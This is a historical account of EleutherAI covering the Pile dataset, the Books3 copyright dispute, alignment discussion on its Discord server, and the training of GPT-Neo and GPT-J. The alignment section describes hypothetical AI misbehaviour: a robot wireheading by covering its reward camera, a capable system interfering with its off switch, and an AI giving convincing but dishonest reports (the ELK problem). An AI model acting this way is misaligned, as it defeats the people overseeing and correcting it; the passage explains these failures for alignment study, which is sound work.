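Gao and colleagues tested whether variety helped by training three identical models of 1.3 billion parameters, one each on 40-gigabyte samples of the Pile, CC-100 and unfiltered Common Crawl. They scored the models in bits per byte, the average amount of information a model would need to reconstruct each byte of a text, so lower is better. The formula is (*T*/*B*) × *ℓ*/ln 2, where *ℓ* is the average loss per token and *T*/*B* is tokens per byte, about 0.29 for the Pile. Unlike perplexity, bits per byte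 allows a fair comparison between models that split text into tokens differently.

On text held back from the Pile, the Pile model scored 0.94, the Common Crawl model 1.13 and the CC-100 model 1.33, where lower is better. This test favoured the Pile model because the text came from the Pile's own 22 sources. But the Pile model also did better on an independent test using Wikipedia articles, with a lower perplexity than the CC-100 model (5.6 against 8.3). On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, the two scored almost the same, at 50.1% and 49.7%. Training on the Pile therefore made a model better at specialised text without making it worse at ordinary prose, which was roughly what EleutherAI had hoped for.

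Surprisingly, a model trained on CC-100 did worse on the Pile's text than one trained on unfiltered Common Crawl. Gao and colleagues suspected that CC-100 had been filtered too strictly. Its makers had removed pages very unlike Wikipedia, and much of the Pile, such as computer code, is very unlike Wikipedia too.

The researchers also tested GPT-3 on the Pile and found it comparatively weak on research papers, legal text and code. Although the group had set out to compete with OpenAI, relations were fairly friendly. OpenAI gave the researchers access and free credits for the tests, and they thanked the company in the paper.

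### What to leave out

Some of the earliest internal arguments that members described in public were over decisions about the data. In principle, Gao and colleagues preferred to document offensive text rather than remove it. They measured profanity in each source and listed the words that most often appeared near terms for sex, religion and race. "Criminal" and "scary" were among the four words most strongly associated with phrases such as "black man". They argued that a person can read something racist without becoming racist, and that models would have to learn to do the same. Leahy told VentureBeat that a model should "learn all that can be learned about evil" and use that knowledge to become good.

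Gao and colleagues conceded that no existing model could do that, so they left some sources out. One was the US Congressional Record, the official account of debates in Congress since 1800, because they had found a large amount of extremely racist material in it. Another was Literotica, a website for erotic stories, which members had already downloaded and processed. It contained racial fetishes and needed more checking than they had given the other sources. It would also have been the Pile's only short fiction, because they had decided that fan fiction was too much trouble to collect.

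Presser argued hard for Literotica and thought it "totally lame" to drop it, according to his account in a 2021 Hacker News discussion. His response to the exclusion of the Congressional Record was "Big deal, who the hell cares?", although he admitted that he did not know what it was. Alan D. Thompson, who writes about AI models on his website LifeArchitect, reproduced the account.

In private messages, a colleague changed Presser's mind about the congressional record. She pointed out that black people had been slaves for half of American history and unable to vote for about three quarters of it, so the record was likely to be full of racism. Members had considered including it only because they were including the proceedings of the European Parliament. Presser concluded that putting such text into models by default would be a very bad idea, and that the others "had just been trying to do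 good work". He did not report changing his mind about Literotica.

This is one man's account, written after the event, but he had little reason to make himself look foolish. The people doing the work made the decision, and the persuasion that mattered took place in private, although members usually discussed everything openly on the server. The stakes were modest. Presser put the Congressional Record at between 1 and 15 gigabytes, less than 2% of the Pile, and anyone who wanted the Literotica files could still download them from The Eye. Leaving a source out of the standard version while letting others add it back is a typical open-source compromise, which guards against careless use but doesn't stop determined users.

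Members also considered using Discord conversations but decided against it, partly because, according to the *FAQ*, people who chat there may not expect their messages to end up in a public dataset. They were less strict about YouTube and collected subtitles with an unofficial tool that broke the site's terms of service. By their own count, five of the 22 sources had neither the authors' consent nor the approval of the sites they came from. They argued that most of these datasets were already circulating widely, so including them did little extra harm.

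### Books3

Books3 caused more trouble than any other part of the Pile. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on two undisclosed collections called Books1 and Books2, and Presser wanted independent developers to have something comparable. He found that The Eye held a copy of Bibliotik, a library of pirated books, and converted about 196,000 of them to plain text in a week with a script by the late open-access activist Aaron Swartz. He told WIRED that he and his friends "almost didn't release the data sets at all because of copyright concerns". Gao and colleagues acknowledged that the source had no right to distribute the books, but argued that non-commercial use for training was fair use under American law.

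The Atlantic's *Revealed* (2023) identified more than 170,000 of the books in Books3, including 33 by Margaret Atwood, and reported that Meta and Bloomberg had trained models on them. A Danish anti-piracy group forced Books3 offline in July 2023, but copies had already spread, as Quartz's *The pipeline that fed creative work into AI systems* noted. Creative Commons' *Towards a Books Data Commons for AI Training* (2024) reported that authors had cited the dataset in lawsuits against OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Bloomberg. Presser sympathised with the authors but argued that without Books3 only rich companies could build such models. Matthew Butterick, a lawyer for some of the authors, told WIRED that giving away other people's work was theft, not open source. In June 2025 EleutherAI announced the Common Pile, a replacement made from openly licensed text.

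### The fear of acceleration

Leahy wrote the paper's section on alignment. In it he concedes that the Pile "could potentially accelerate AI timelines", an unusual admission in a paper announcing a dataset, and gives three reasons for releasing it anyway.

The first reason is that competition and curiosity make it nearly impossible to halt technology. That may be true, but the critics of acceleration were asking for time, and it may still be possible to slow a technology down. The second is that researchers can solve alignment only by building systems, testing them and learning from hopefully survivable failures. This is the most substantial of the three, and it depends on whether safety researchers would learn more from open models and data than everyone else. The third is that powerful models must be able to read immoral text without imitating it. This may justify including unpleasant text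 in a dataset, but it has little to do with the pace of AI development.

Gao and colleagues hoped that thorough documentation would at least encourage others to be careful. By January 2022, when the datasheet appeared, AI21, the Israeli company that had followed OpenAI's release schedule for GPT-2, had trained its large commercial model Jurassic-1 on the Pile. The makers of the Chinese model Wu Dao had used it too, and researchers at Anthropic, a new company concerned with AI safety, had trained models on parts of it for a study of alignment.

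## AI alignment discussion on the server, 2020 to early 2022

In its first months the server had one alignment channel, #alignment. In EleutherAI's *The past and future of AI alignment at Eleuther*, Curtis Huebner (2023), a member, recalled that many core members thought the subject important but that it "was not the primary focus". They talked about it while working on other projects. Huebner's account is more believable than EleutherAI's 2021 claim that safety research had always been a primary motivation, because it is less flattering. Over the next two years the channel grew into a whole section of the server, and some members began to publish their own ideas about alignment.

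### Channels and reading groups

Most descriptions of this growth date from 2022 or later, so it is hard to say exactly what existed when. In July 2021 EleutherAI reported that several groups on the server were expanding their safety work, but it named no reading group. About eighteen months later, in a second retrospective, it called its reading groups probably the most notable success of "this period and the one before it", which together ran from July 2021 to March 2022. The heading dates the start of the later period to January 2021, evidently a slip for 2022. If the remark is accurate, at least one reading group was meeting before the end of 2021, though it is unclear which.

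One group, for beginners, used a modified version of the *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum*, which the researcher Richard Ngo had compiled for a course that began in Cambridge, England. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as a person. The course opened with forecasts of when transformative AI might arrive and with *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay by Rich Sutton arguing that simple methods with more computing power keep beating methods that rely on human expertise. Members who had gathered to copy GPT-3 probably already agreed with Sutton. The second week covered how an AI system might acquire goals its makers did not intend. Phang and colleagues had not published the server's version by October 2022, so it is unclear what the members had changed.

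EleutherAI considered the interpretability reading group the most notable. Its members looked for new papers on the subject and invited the authors to present them. People on the server also wrote code for interpretability research. The organiser of an *AI Alignment Reading Group* at Oregon State University pointed participants to EleutherAI's program for finding "knowledge neurons", the places where a model stores a fact. A researcher might look for the parts of the network that contribute most when the model completes "The capital of France is", weaken them, and check whether the model becomes less likely to answer "Paris".

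Phang and colleagues also mentioned regular voice sessions for reading groups and for discussing alignment. Newcomers presumably could not search these afterwards, so this part of the discussion was less open than the rest. A doctoral student asked for help on LessWrong in a post titled *looking for an alignment tutor*, and one reader recommended two of the server's text channels, #alignment-general and #alignment-beginners, and reported getting useful answers on the same day. However, the student cited essays from mid-2022, so the exchange does not prove that the channels had those names in 2021. By the end of 2021 the server certainly had an alignment channel and regular discussion, and it probably had a reading group, but the rest may have come later.

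### The ideas under discussion

Some of the discussion was about prosaic alignment, which means aligning AI built with present methods. For example, a language model that imitates internet text may say that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis because many people write that it does, though doctors have found no good evidence for it. Someone working on prosaic alignment would try to get the most accurate answer the model can give, perhaps by rewording the question or training the model further. The approach made sense to anyone who thought, as Leahy did, that current techniques might be enough to build powerful AI. However, methods that work on today's models may fail on much more capable ones. Huebner accepted this but still wanted people to test such methods, because some faults appear only in practice.

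Inner alignment is the problem of getting a system to pursue the goal that its training rewards, which is separate from choosing the right goal to reward (outer alignment). A program learning a video game might, for example, earn points for touching a coin that is always at the right-hand end of its practice levels. It could learn to look for coins or to run right, and both habits would earn the same points. The difference would show only on a level with the coin on the left. Members also discussed mesa-optimisation, where the trained system itself searches for ways to reach a goal. This makes inner alignment failures more serious, because a program that plans could pursue the wrong goal competently, while one that merely runs right will get stuck against a wall.

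Embedded agency concerns a simplification in the usual picture of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. The introductory diagram shows an agent outside its environment, acting on it and receiving rewards from it. In reality, both the agent and whatever calculates its reward run on hardware inside that environment. A cleaning robot, for instance, might get its reward from a camera that counts dirty patches on the floor. Instead of cleaning, it could cover the camera. This would be wireheading, in which an AI takes over its own reward signal rather than doing what people wanted.

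By late 2022 EleutherAI had extended this worry to every means of correcting an AI after its release. An off switch is also part of the robot's environment, so a capable enough robot could interfere with it. Members planned to look for wireheading in Minetest, an open-source game similar to Minecraft. Huebner conceded that they had seen no such problem in any deployed system. The student who wanted a tutor had a more basic doubt, which was whether training with rewards would produce a robot that cares about reward. A robot that cared only about reward would certainly cover the camera, but training might simply give it a habit of cleaning floors. The student had found some help in an essay by a researcher known as TurnTrout, who was also on EleutherAI's server.

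Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, means getting an AI system to report what it knows when people cannot check the answer. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, described the problem in a report in December 2021 and then offered prizes for proposals. The report's example was an AI guarding a diamond. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the security camera, the AI may have worked out what happened, but the people watching still see a diamond. If they had trained the AI by rewarding answers that looked right to them, honest answers and merely convincing ones would have earned the same reward in every case they could check, so they could not know which kind the AI had learned to give.

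Some server members won prizes or honourable mentions for their ELK proposals. Huebner thought the ELK report was typical of a young field, in which one person proposes a strategy and another finds a counterexample, often a fatal one. Huebner therefore did not want EleutherAI to commit to any one plan.

### Leo Gao on what language models learn

On 2 June 2021 Leo Gao, who had led the work on the Pile, published *Thoughts on the Alignment Implications of Scaling Language Models* on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. EleutherAI called the post its first contribution to the wider alignment community and a summary of many of its members' ideas, but Gao described it as personal intuition that experiments would probably prove wrong within a year.

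In the post, Gao asked whether a program that learns only to predict text could learn what people value, starting with the example of Wikipedia. A program could predict Wikipedia's articles by learning which words tend to follow which. It could also learn about sunsets, geese and the people who write about them, and work out what those people would write. In principle, it could even simulate every particle on Earth, including Wikipedia's editors. Learning the word patterns takes by far the least computation, and it is good enough for predicting Wikipedia alone.

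If tweets are added to the training data, a program that relies only on word patterns has to learn a mostly new set, because tweets read nothing like an encyclopaedia, while a program that has learned about people can reuse most of what it learned, since people write both. With each further kind of text, the difficulty of relying on word patterns rises quickly, while the difficulty of modelling people and things rises much more slowly. Eventually it becomes easier to model the people. Gao compared this to a coin toss. A random-number generator can reproduce a list of heads and tails, but to reproduce a sharp video of the coin in the air, it may be easier to simulate the coin.

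Gao called the relevant property of the data its resolution, meaning how many possible states of the world a reader can rule out from the text. A developer can raise it by adding more languages, images or video. The Pile suited the argument well because it contained many kinds of text.

People write about what matters to them, so a model that represents people well should also contain some representation of their values. Alignment by default is the hope that this will happen without special effort. In an email titled *Meeting time for AI alignment reading group*, the organiser of the Oregon State group called the idea optimistic and said it relied on "some combination of finetuning, interpretability tools and luck".

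Gao wanted to extract these values and use them as a reward model, a program that scores how good an outcome is. One way was to train the language model further on a rough stand-in for values, such as the ETHICS dataset of moral questions, in the hope that it would draw on what it had already learned. Another was to use interpretability tools to find the relevant part of the network. A developer could then train a second AI to seek outcomes that score well. Suppose a household robot could tidy a room by throwing away a box of old letters. A hand-written rule that rewards tidiness would score this highly, but a reward model taken from a language model might give it a low score, because many people have written about treasuring old letters. Gao thought values were too complicated to write down by hand, and learned systems generally handle such complexity better.

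The main difficulty is that a score can be good enough for casual use and still fail when a machine searches hard for the highest score. Gao measured this kind of selection in bits. Picking the best of *n* attempts applies about log₂ *n* bits, so the best of eight gives three bits and the best of a million about twenty. Suppose one plan in a million is terrible but gets the top score from the reward model. Someone comparing ten plans will almost never come across it, but a machine searching ten million will almost certainly find it and choose it for its high score.

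Charlie Steiner, a reader on the forum, raised the same difficulty and compared it to DeepDream, a Google program that filled pictures with dogs by altering them to strengthen an image-recognition network's response. Gao did not claim to have a solution. In the post, Gao estimated that the scheme had about a 10% chance of producing even a system aligned well enough to help researchers with the harder problem of aligning a more powerful one.

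Gao also worried that models might never learn more than word patterns. Such a model could give the same answers as one that understood people, then fail when the world changed. It would still be useful, so companies would have no reason to avoid it, but it would contain no values to extract, a combination Gao considered the worst for safety.

The post also considers how quickly models might learn to reason. Training rewards correct grammar more than factual accuracy, so models learn grammar first. They might spend a long time memorising town names and common typing errors, then improve at logic quite suddenly once they had learned the easier patterns. The usual measure of training progress would give little warning of this. Progress might also stall before that point, in which case language models would never become dangerous enough to need aligning. Gao thought it unwise to bet on a permanent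 barrier, because researchers had always overcome earlier ones. That judgment has held up well, although later models learned to reason partly through training methods other than predicting text.

### Jokes about infinity and extinction

Some of the server's jokes required background reading. In its first retrospective, EleutherAI wrote that its alignment memes were hilarious to the three people who knew what FDT was. FDT is functional decision theory, which researchers at MIRI developed. Under FDT, an agent chooses as though it were deciding for every copy of its own reasoning. Suppose you play a game against an exact copy of yourself. Each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The usual argument therefore favors betrayal. FDT favors cooperation, because your copy will do the same as you. This situation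 is more realistic for software, since software can be copied.

Early in 2022 a member called AI_WAIFU posted a "galaxy-brain idea" about catgirls, cartoon women with cat ears, that addressed a real problem in decision theory. A standard agent gives each outcome a number, its utility, and picks the plan *π* with the largest expected utility:

Σ *P*(*M*) × *U*(*M*(*π*))

*M* ranges over possible universes, *P*(*M*) is the probability of each, and *M*(*π*) is what happens in that universe under the plan. Let utility be the number of catgirls. If a plan has a 1/2 chance of producing 2 catgirls, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on forever, every term in the sum equals 1 and the total is infinite. A plan that produces twice as many also has an infinite total, so the agent cannot tell that it is better.

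The usual remedy is to cap utility, but an agent near the cap hardly cares about further gains. AI_WAIFU suggested a separate scale for each universe, on which the worst available plan scores 0 and the best scores 1. The agent would then pursue infinitely many catgirls where that was possible and a finite number where it was not. AI_WAIFU admitted to having no proof. One drawback is that a universe in which the agent could create at most ten catgirls would count as much as an equally likely one in which it could create a billion. It is also unclear how to score a finite number on a scale whose top is infinite.

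An outsider called Zermelane described the server as "an unexpectedly terrifying place", where people would talk happily about practical work and a good benchmark result, then joke just as happily about AGI taking the Earth apart. Gao, who posted as bmk, made the best-known of these jokes, comparing the situation to the Manhattan Project. In Gao's version, the project had a hundred-thousandth of the money, a staff of "random nobodies from the internet" and five Soviet Unions to compete with. Its bomb was also expected to set fire to the atmosphere, which the original physicists had worried about but calculated would almost certainly not happen.

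Engineers who would never have read a paper on human extinction could learn about the subject from jokes like these. The jokes may also have made the danger easier to live with, since people could laugh about it and go back to training models.

### Making alignment respectable

In 2022 Leahy said this mixture had been deliberate. Many machine-learning researchers saw alignment as a strange interest of some people in Berkeley, where MIRI is based. EleutherAI followed the researchers' own norms and had trained large models, which gave its members "street cred" that a stranger talking about logical induction (MIRI's theory of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements) did not have. Leahy said alignment had high status on the server and people took it seriously.

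Leahy took a similar message to people who study AI ethics. Leahy and Biderman (2021) argued in *The Hard Problem of Aligning AI to Human Values* that a model is fundamentally broken if reading unethical text is enough to make it dangerous. They considered OpenAI's filters and human moderators a useful temporary fix that did not address the underlying fault. Both hackers who disliked OpenAI's restrictions and researchers worried about misaligned AI could agree with this argument.

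As evidence that the plan had worked, Leahy mentioned several unnamed professors who had come to the server because of scaling and left thinking that alignment might matter. He added that four of the five core members who changed jobs because of EleutherAI had gone into alignment, though he did not call the effort a resounding success.

Shivanshu Purohit is the clearest recorded case of someone whose interest in AI safety began on the server. He came to see the danger of superhuman intelligence as real and present, which was the kind of change Leahy wanted, though this is only one person's experience.

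Established alignment researchers also spent time with the group. Gao thanked Steven Byrnes and Dan Hendrycks, who both worked on AI safety elsewhere, for discussing the June 2021 post. Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, wrote in the second retrospective that EleutherAI's chief virtue was "to be wrong in interesting and useful ways". Their presence must have helped the server's reputation and given curious engineers someone to ask questions. But they already cared about alignment, so their involvement isn't evidence that the server persuaded anyone to care about it.

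The members' published reflections suggest that many people joined for reasons other than alignment. Only three of the eight 2021 contributors in the second retrospective mentioned alignment, and none of them credited the server with first interesting them in it. One of the others had been looking for an open-source alternative to GitHub's programming assistant, and another for software that could tell stories. Such small samples prove little, but they are consistent with a server where anyone could help train a model, or just chat, without joining discussions about human extinction.

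The server also spread enthusiasm for scaling. Its first retrospective opens by describing a band of "indomitable nerds" holding out against the "scaling-deniers", and Leahy's professors had originally come for scaling. Gao considered whether writing about the power of scaling might be harmful, but concluded that it was too late to worry because OpenAI had already published its GPT-3 paper. Several companies were by then competing to build larger models, so Gao was probably right that one forum post would make little difference, but a public server full of people training such models could have had more influence.

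Michaël Trazzi, who interviewed Leahy in 2022, tried to compare the harm EleutherAI did by making machine-learning researchers more interested in scaling with the benefit of making them more interested in alignment. Taking the harm done by the GPT-3 paper as one unit, he estimated EleutherAI's harm at 0.025 to 0.1, since GPT-3 had already created most of the interest in scaling, and the benefit at 0.2 to 1. On these figures the benefit was at least twice the harm, but they are guesses, and Trazzi based his estimate of the benefit partly on Leahy's story about the professors. Leahy also applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on catastrophic risks. According to someone who assessed the application, the fund turned EleutherAI down because the server seemed to do mostly capabilities research. The fund did offer to consider alignment research by some of the same people.

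In 2022 Phang and colleagues compared EleutherAI with BigScience, an open-model collaboration, and LAION, a volunteer group that published large datasets of captioned images. They wrote that both had little or no focus on technical alignment or existential risk. Both groups did pay attention to other harms. BigScience attached conditions on use to its releases, and LAION published a program for detecting sexual and other unsuitable images. Phang and colleagues were EleutherAI members with an interest in making the group stand out, but their comparison supports part of Leahy's claim. Open-source AI work evidently does not lead people to alignment by itself, so EleutherAI's founders and early members probably brought the concern with them. The comparison also suggests that their influence had limits, because BigScience had not taken up EleutherAI's interest in alignment by October 2022, even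 though Stella Biderman and others worked with both groups.

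## Training and releasing GPT-Neo and GPT-J in 2021

While members discussed alignment, the server's main project was still to train a free model as large as GPT-3. They never managed to, but in 2021 they released three smaller models, the largest of which had 6 billion parameters, about 3.5% of GPT-3's 175 billion.

### Splitting a model across many chips

The volunteers wrote their first training code, GPT-Neo, for the TPUs that Google lent them. One chip would take far too long to train a large model, so the work has to be split across several. *Mesh-TensorFlow* (Shazeer, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) described two ways to split it.

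In data parallelism, every chip holds a complete copy of the model and processes different passages. Each chip computes an adjustment to the parameters, and all the chips apply the sum of these adjustments, so the copies stay identical. This works only if the whole model fits in one chip's memory. Ecosyste.ms' *Mesh Transformer JAX* lists the saved training file for EleutherAI's 6-billion-parameter model at 61 gigabytes, because training needs several extra numbers for each parameter. Even the Nvidia chips the group used later had only 40 gigabytes of memory each.

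Model parallelism divides the model itself. If a layer has 16,384 units, for example, each of eight chips can hold and calculate 2,048 of them, and the chips then add up their partial results to get the layer's output. They must do this at every layer, and slow connections leave them waiting for one another. Large clusters usually combine the two methods by treating the chips as a grid, where each row works on the same passages and the chips in a column all hold the same slice of the model.

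Mesh TensorFlow is a Google library for describing such grids. The programmer gives each dimension of every table of numbers a name, such as "batch" or "hidden", and specifies which dimensions to split along which side of the grid. Shazeer and colleagues used it to train a model with almost 5 billion parameters on 512 TPU cores. The library is easy to misuse, because a poor layout can make every chip repeat the same work and still give correct answers, leaving slow speed as the only sign of a problem.

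The library was also built on TensorFlow, whose documentation EleutherAI called a "kafkaesque nightmare". Sid Black discovered that two functions with almost the same name did different things. One crash happened in only one of Leo Gao's software installations, and Gao fixed it by moving a single line to the top of a program. Volunteers did this work in their spare time, often at night.

### Why the free TPUs were not enough

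EleutherAI's early project page, *GPT-Neo*, reported that the code should handle models the size of GPT-3, and that members had trained a model with 200 billion parameters for a single step. A step is one adjustment of the parameters, and a full training run takes hundreds of thousands of steps. The test showed that a model of that size would fit on the chips, but not that anyone could finish training it.

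Members concluded that Google's free TPUs could not train a model of GPT-3's size in under two years, as VentureBeat reported in early 2021. A rough calculation supports them. Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, according to EleutherAI's *GPT-J 6B*. The TPU cluster that the group used later in 2021, with much better software, managed 5.4 × 10¹⁵ useful operations per second:

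3.1 × 10²³ ÷ 5.4 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 5.7 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 1.8 years

The GPT-Neo code was less than half as efficient, so training with it would have taken about four years on the same cluster. Few volunteers would have waited that long, and GPT-3 would have been out of date by the end.

### The CoreWeave agreement

CoreWeave, an American cryptocurrency miner that also rented out computers for graphics and machine learning, approached EleutherAI in late 2020. Work began around Christmas, and Stella Biderman announced the agreement on the Discord server on 2 January 2021, the day after the Pile paper appeared.

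CoreWeave would provide enough graphics chips (GPUs) to train a model of GPT-3's size. In return, EleutherAI would thank the company "very loudly", publish the weights for anyone to use, and distil the model, which means training a smaller model that is cheaper to run to imitate it. No money would change hands. Biderman pointed out that the group had already planned to distil the model and publish the weights, so it was giving up almost nothing.

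According to *Language Models Want to Be Free*, CoreWeave wanted a model its customers could use and planned to host copies for those who paid. EleutherAI had no plans to sell access itself. Biderman said it was CoreWeave that wanted to break Microsoft's monopoly. This made commercial sense, since a small cloud company could compete only if somebody built an alternative to GPT-3. The volunteers wanted the model to be free on principle, which would also allow CoreWeave to make money from it.

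From January 2021, the agreement also made it harder for the group to decide against releasing its planned copy of GPT-3, because that would have meant breaking a promise to the company that supplied the hardware. Leahy had made no such promise in 2019 and was free to withhold his copy of GPT-2. The 2021 arrangement seems to have been informal, so members could probably still have backed out.

Members hoped to finish as early as August 2021. They started a new codebase for GPUs, GPT-NeoX, and by spring they believed it could handle a model with 175 billion parameters. Then a worldwide GPU shortage delayed the hardware. Leahy told people on the server that the completion date moved back a week every time they asked for it.

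### GPT-Neo, March 2021

After finishing the Pile, members used the TPUs to train two GPT-Neo models on it, with 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. Then, as EleutherAI put it, they "promptly forgot about them". They saw the models as trials for a far larger one, and paid more attention to the faults in the code than to the models it had produced.

On 21 March 2021 Black wrote on the server that they had "finally" released weights that had been on their hard drives "for ages". The archive record of the code, EleutherAI's *GPT-Neo* (2021), has the same date. EleutherAI later wrote that the models had been in storage for several months. This is probably slightly exaggerated, since members trained them after finishing the Pile at the end of 2020. Anyone could download the weights from The Eye, and a notebook let people run the models or train them further on their own text. In the same notice,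 EleutherAI announced that it would mostly archive the code and move on to GPT-NeoX.

The members did not expect many people to care about their "small models". When people did, Biderman wrote "Damn" on the server and Charles Foster wrote "Whoa". The group celebrated in early April by announcing that it was now called GooseAI and would build a search engine for geese. WIRED ran an article about the models, and by July people had downloaded them more than 100,000 times from Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models.

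The enthusiasm was for a model that people could download and do what they liked with, while GPT-3 still required an application. It was not due to the models' quality. Leahy told VentureBeat that GPT-Neo "somewhat underperforms" GPT-3 models of equal size, and the smaller GPT-Neo was worse than GPT-2 on two of four common tests.

The release of GPT-Neo was much less deliberate than the one Leahy had planned, debated in public and called off in 2019. EleutherAI's retrospective describes no comparable discussion beforehand, and attributes the delay to distraction rather than caution. But members had intended from the beginning to publish whatever they built, and Leahy had defended the release of the Pile in its paper. They seem to have applied the same policy of openness to GPT-Neo by default.

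Phang and colleagues later wrote that the group gave "serious consideration" to releasing its major work, citing the group's essay on why to release a large language model and the paper on a later model, GPT-NeoX-20B. There is less evidence of such consideration for GPT-Neo. Members had also badly underestimated how many people would use the model, which weakened any judgment about how much harm it might do, since that depends partly on the number of users.

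### GPT-J, June 2021

The GPU shortage left the group with spare TPUs. Aran Komatsuzaki proposed using them for a larger model, GPT-J, and chose its overall design, and Ben Wang wrote the code and ran the experiments. In smaller roles, Gao tested comparison models, Janko Prester built a web demo, and Laurence Golding added features to the demo. Komatsuzaki wrote that the project took far fewer hours of work than other large models had.

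Wang's new code, Mesh Transformer JAX, replaced TensorFlow with JAX, a newer Google library that had not been ready for such work in 2020. On the same cluster, it trained a 6-billion-parameter model at 151,000 tokens per second, slightly faster than the old code trained a 2.7-billion-parameter model. Given the difference in model size, the new code was about 2.25 times as efficient.

GPT-J, like GPT-3, is a transformer. It has 28 layers and can take 2,048 tokens into account at once. Each layer has an attention part, which lets the model draw on earlier words, and a feedforward part, which processes each word separately. In GPT-3 the feedforward part waits for the result of the attention part. In GPT-J both start from the same input *x*, and the layer produces, leaving out a rescaling step,

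*x* + attention(*x*) + feedforward(*x*)

The chips can therefore combine their partial results once per layer instead of twice. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) reports that this made training 15% faster, with about the same progress in early tests.

GPT-J also differs from GPT-3 in how it keeps track of word order. GPT-3 learns a separate set of numbers for each position in a text. GPT-J uses a technique called rotary position embedding, which takes some of the numbers that represent a word, treats them in pairs as points on a plane, and rotates each point by an angle proportional to the word's position. When the attention part compares words at positions *m* and *n*, the effect of the rotation depends only on the distance *m* − *n*, so the effect is the same for words three places apart at the start of a passage as at the end. EleutherAI later used the technique in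 GPT-NeoX-20B.

Training GPT-J took about five weeks on a TPU v3-256, a cluster with 256 cores of Google's third-generation chip. The model trained on 402 billion tokens over 383,500 steps, or about a million tokens per step. Its saved file is split into eight pieces, so the cluster presumably ran 32 copies of the model, each spread across eight cores.

EleutherAI published the following scores, taking GPT-3's from OpenAI. Besides LAMBADA, the last-word test, they cover three other benchmarks. WinoGrande tests whether a model can identify what an ambiguous word refers to, HellaSwag whether it can choose a sensible ending, and PIQA whether it can predict how everyday objects behave.

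| Model | Public weights | LAMBADA | WinoGrande | HellaSwag | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 1.5B | Yes | 51.2% | 59.4% | 50.9% | 70.8% |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | Yes | 57.2% | 55.0% | 48.9% | 71.1% |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | Yes | 62.2% | 56.5% | 55.8% | 73.0% |
| GPT-3 2.7B | No | 67.1% | 62.3% | 62.8% | 75.6% |
| GPT-J 6B | Yes | 69.7% | 65.3% | 66.1% | 76.5% |
| GPT-3 6.7B | No | 70.3% | 64.5% | 67.4% | 78.0% |
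| GPT-3 175B | No | 76.2% | 70.2% | 78.9% | 81.0% |

GPT-J came within 1.5 percentage points of GPT-3 6.7B on every test and beat it on WinoGrande, although it used about a quarter more computation in training. The full GPT-3 scored much higher. Small differences in the table mean little, because OpenAI and EleutherAI ran the tests slightly differently, and some test questions may have been in both groups' training data.

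EleutherAI learned that such scores can vary widely. Its 2021 table gives GPT-J 66.1% on HellaSwag, but the table in its February 2022 announcement of GPT-NeoX-20B gives the same model 36.5%. On a multiple-choice exam, EleutherAI found that whether a model had to produce the letter of the right answer or the answer itself made about as much difference as whether it had 6.7 billion parameters or 175 billion. It is therefore safer to conclude that GPT-J was roughly comparable to the smaller GPT-3 than that the two were equal.

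### The release date and the reception

Sources disagree about when GPT-J came out. Komatsuzaki's post about it is dated 4 June 2021, Alan D. Thompson's website LifeArchitect gives 8 June, and other sources give 9 June. The most likely date for the public release is 8 June. Wang's message to the server, which began "Today we are releasing the weights", linked to Komatsuzaki's post, so the post had already been written, and 4 June may be the date of a draft. The 9 June date may refer to the same announcement in a later time zone. The Decoder's *GPT-3 alternative* wrongly places the release in July, since the newsletter writer Jack Clark had covered it by 14 June.

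GPT-J needed only a little more than 12 gigabytes of memory to run, as Komatsuzaki explained in a reply quoted in InfoQ's *EleutherAI Open-Sources Six Billion Parameter GPT-3 Clone GPT-J*. A good gaming computer had enough. EleutherAI released the model under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell it. EleutherAI warned people not to deploy GPT-J without further training, supervision or moderation, and never to depend on it for facts, but the licence did not require anyone to follow these warnings.

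Leahy called GPT-J the best open model of its type "by a pretty wide margin" in VentureBeat's *EleutherAI claims new NLP model approaches GPT-3-level performance*. The article credited GPT-J with proving simple mathematical theorems, such as "Any cyclic group is abelian". Komatsuzaki, more modestly, had published the model's attempt at that theorem as an example of how it could imitate the style of a proof while remaining far below human accuracy. Another of his samples was a list of facts about geese, which included the claims that they are the world's biggest birds of prey and can fly at 1,000 miles per hour.

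Clark (2021), in *Import AI 253*, took the release of GPT-J more seriously. In 2019 he had warned Leahy about misuse, and he saw GPT-J as a sign of a "multi-polar AI world", in which more and more groups would build AI and each would decide how to release it. He disagreed with some of EleutherAI's reasons for publishing but was glad that it had written them down.

Clark was more puzzled by Google, which supplied the computing power for these copies while barely acknowledging it. He wondered whether the company's official policy was to spread language models across the internet. Part of the answer is that Google's TPU programme expected the researchers it supported to share their code and models. That rule suited ordinary academic projects, but Google may never have considered what it would mean for a copy of GPT-3. If so, neither Google nor, in the case of GPT-Neo, the volunteers who used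 its chips had made much of a decision about releasing that particular model.

### In what sense they were the largest

Phang and colleagues claimed that each of the group's models was, at its release, the largest public "decoder-only" language model in English. A decoder-only model, such as GPT-3, reads text from left to right and predicts what comes next. There were larger public models with other designs, such as Google's T5, which learns by filling in gaps in a text. The restriction to English also matters, because researchers in China had published PanGu-α, a mainly Chinese model with 13 billion parameters.

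One direct counterexample was an 11-billion-parameter version of Megatron-LM, an Nvidia model design, which someone else had released before either GPT-Neo or GPT-J appeared. Phang and colleagues excluded it in a footnote because it did much worse than far smaller models. Black and colleagues could not get it to work with the code provided, and several other attempts to use the weights had failed to match its reported quality. It is reasonable to exclude a model that nobody could use properly, but this narrows the claim to the largest working model. Even that claim cannot apply to the smaller GPT-Neo, which had fewer parameters than GPT-2.

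### GPT-NeoX-20B, February 2022

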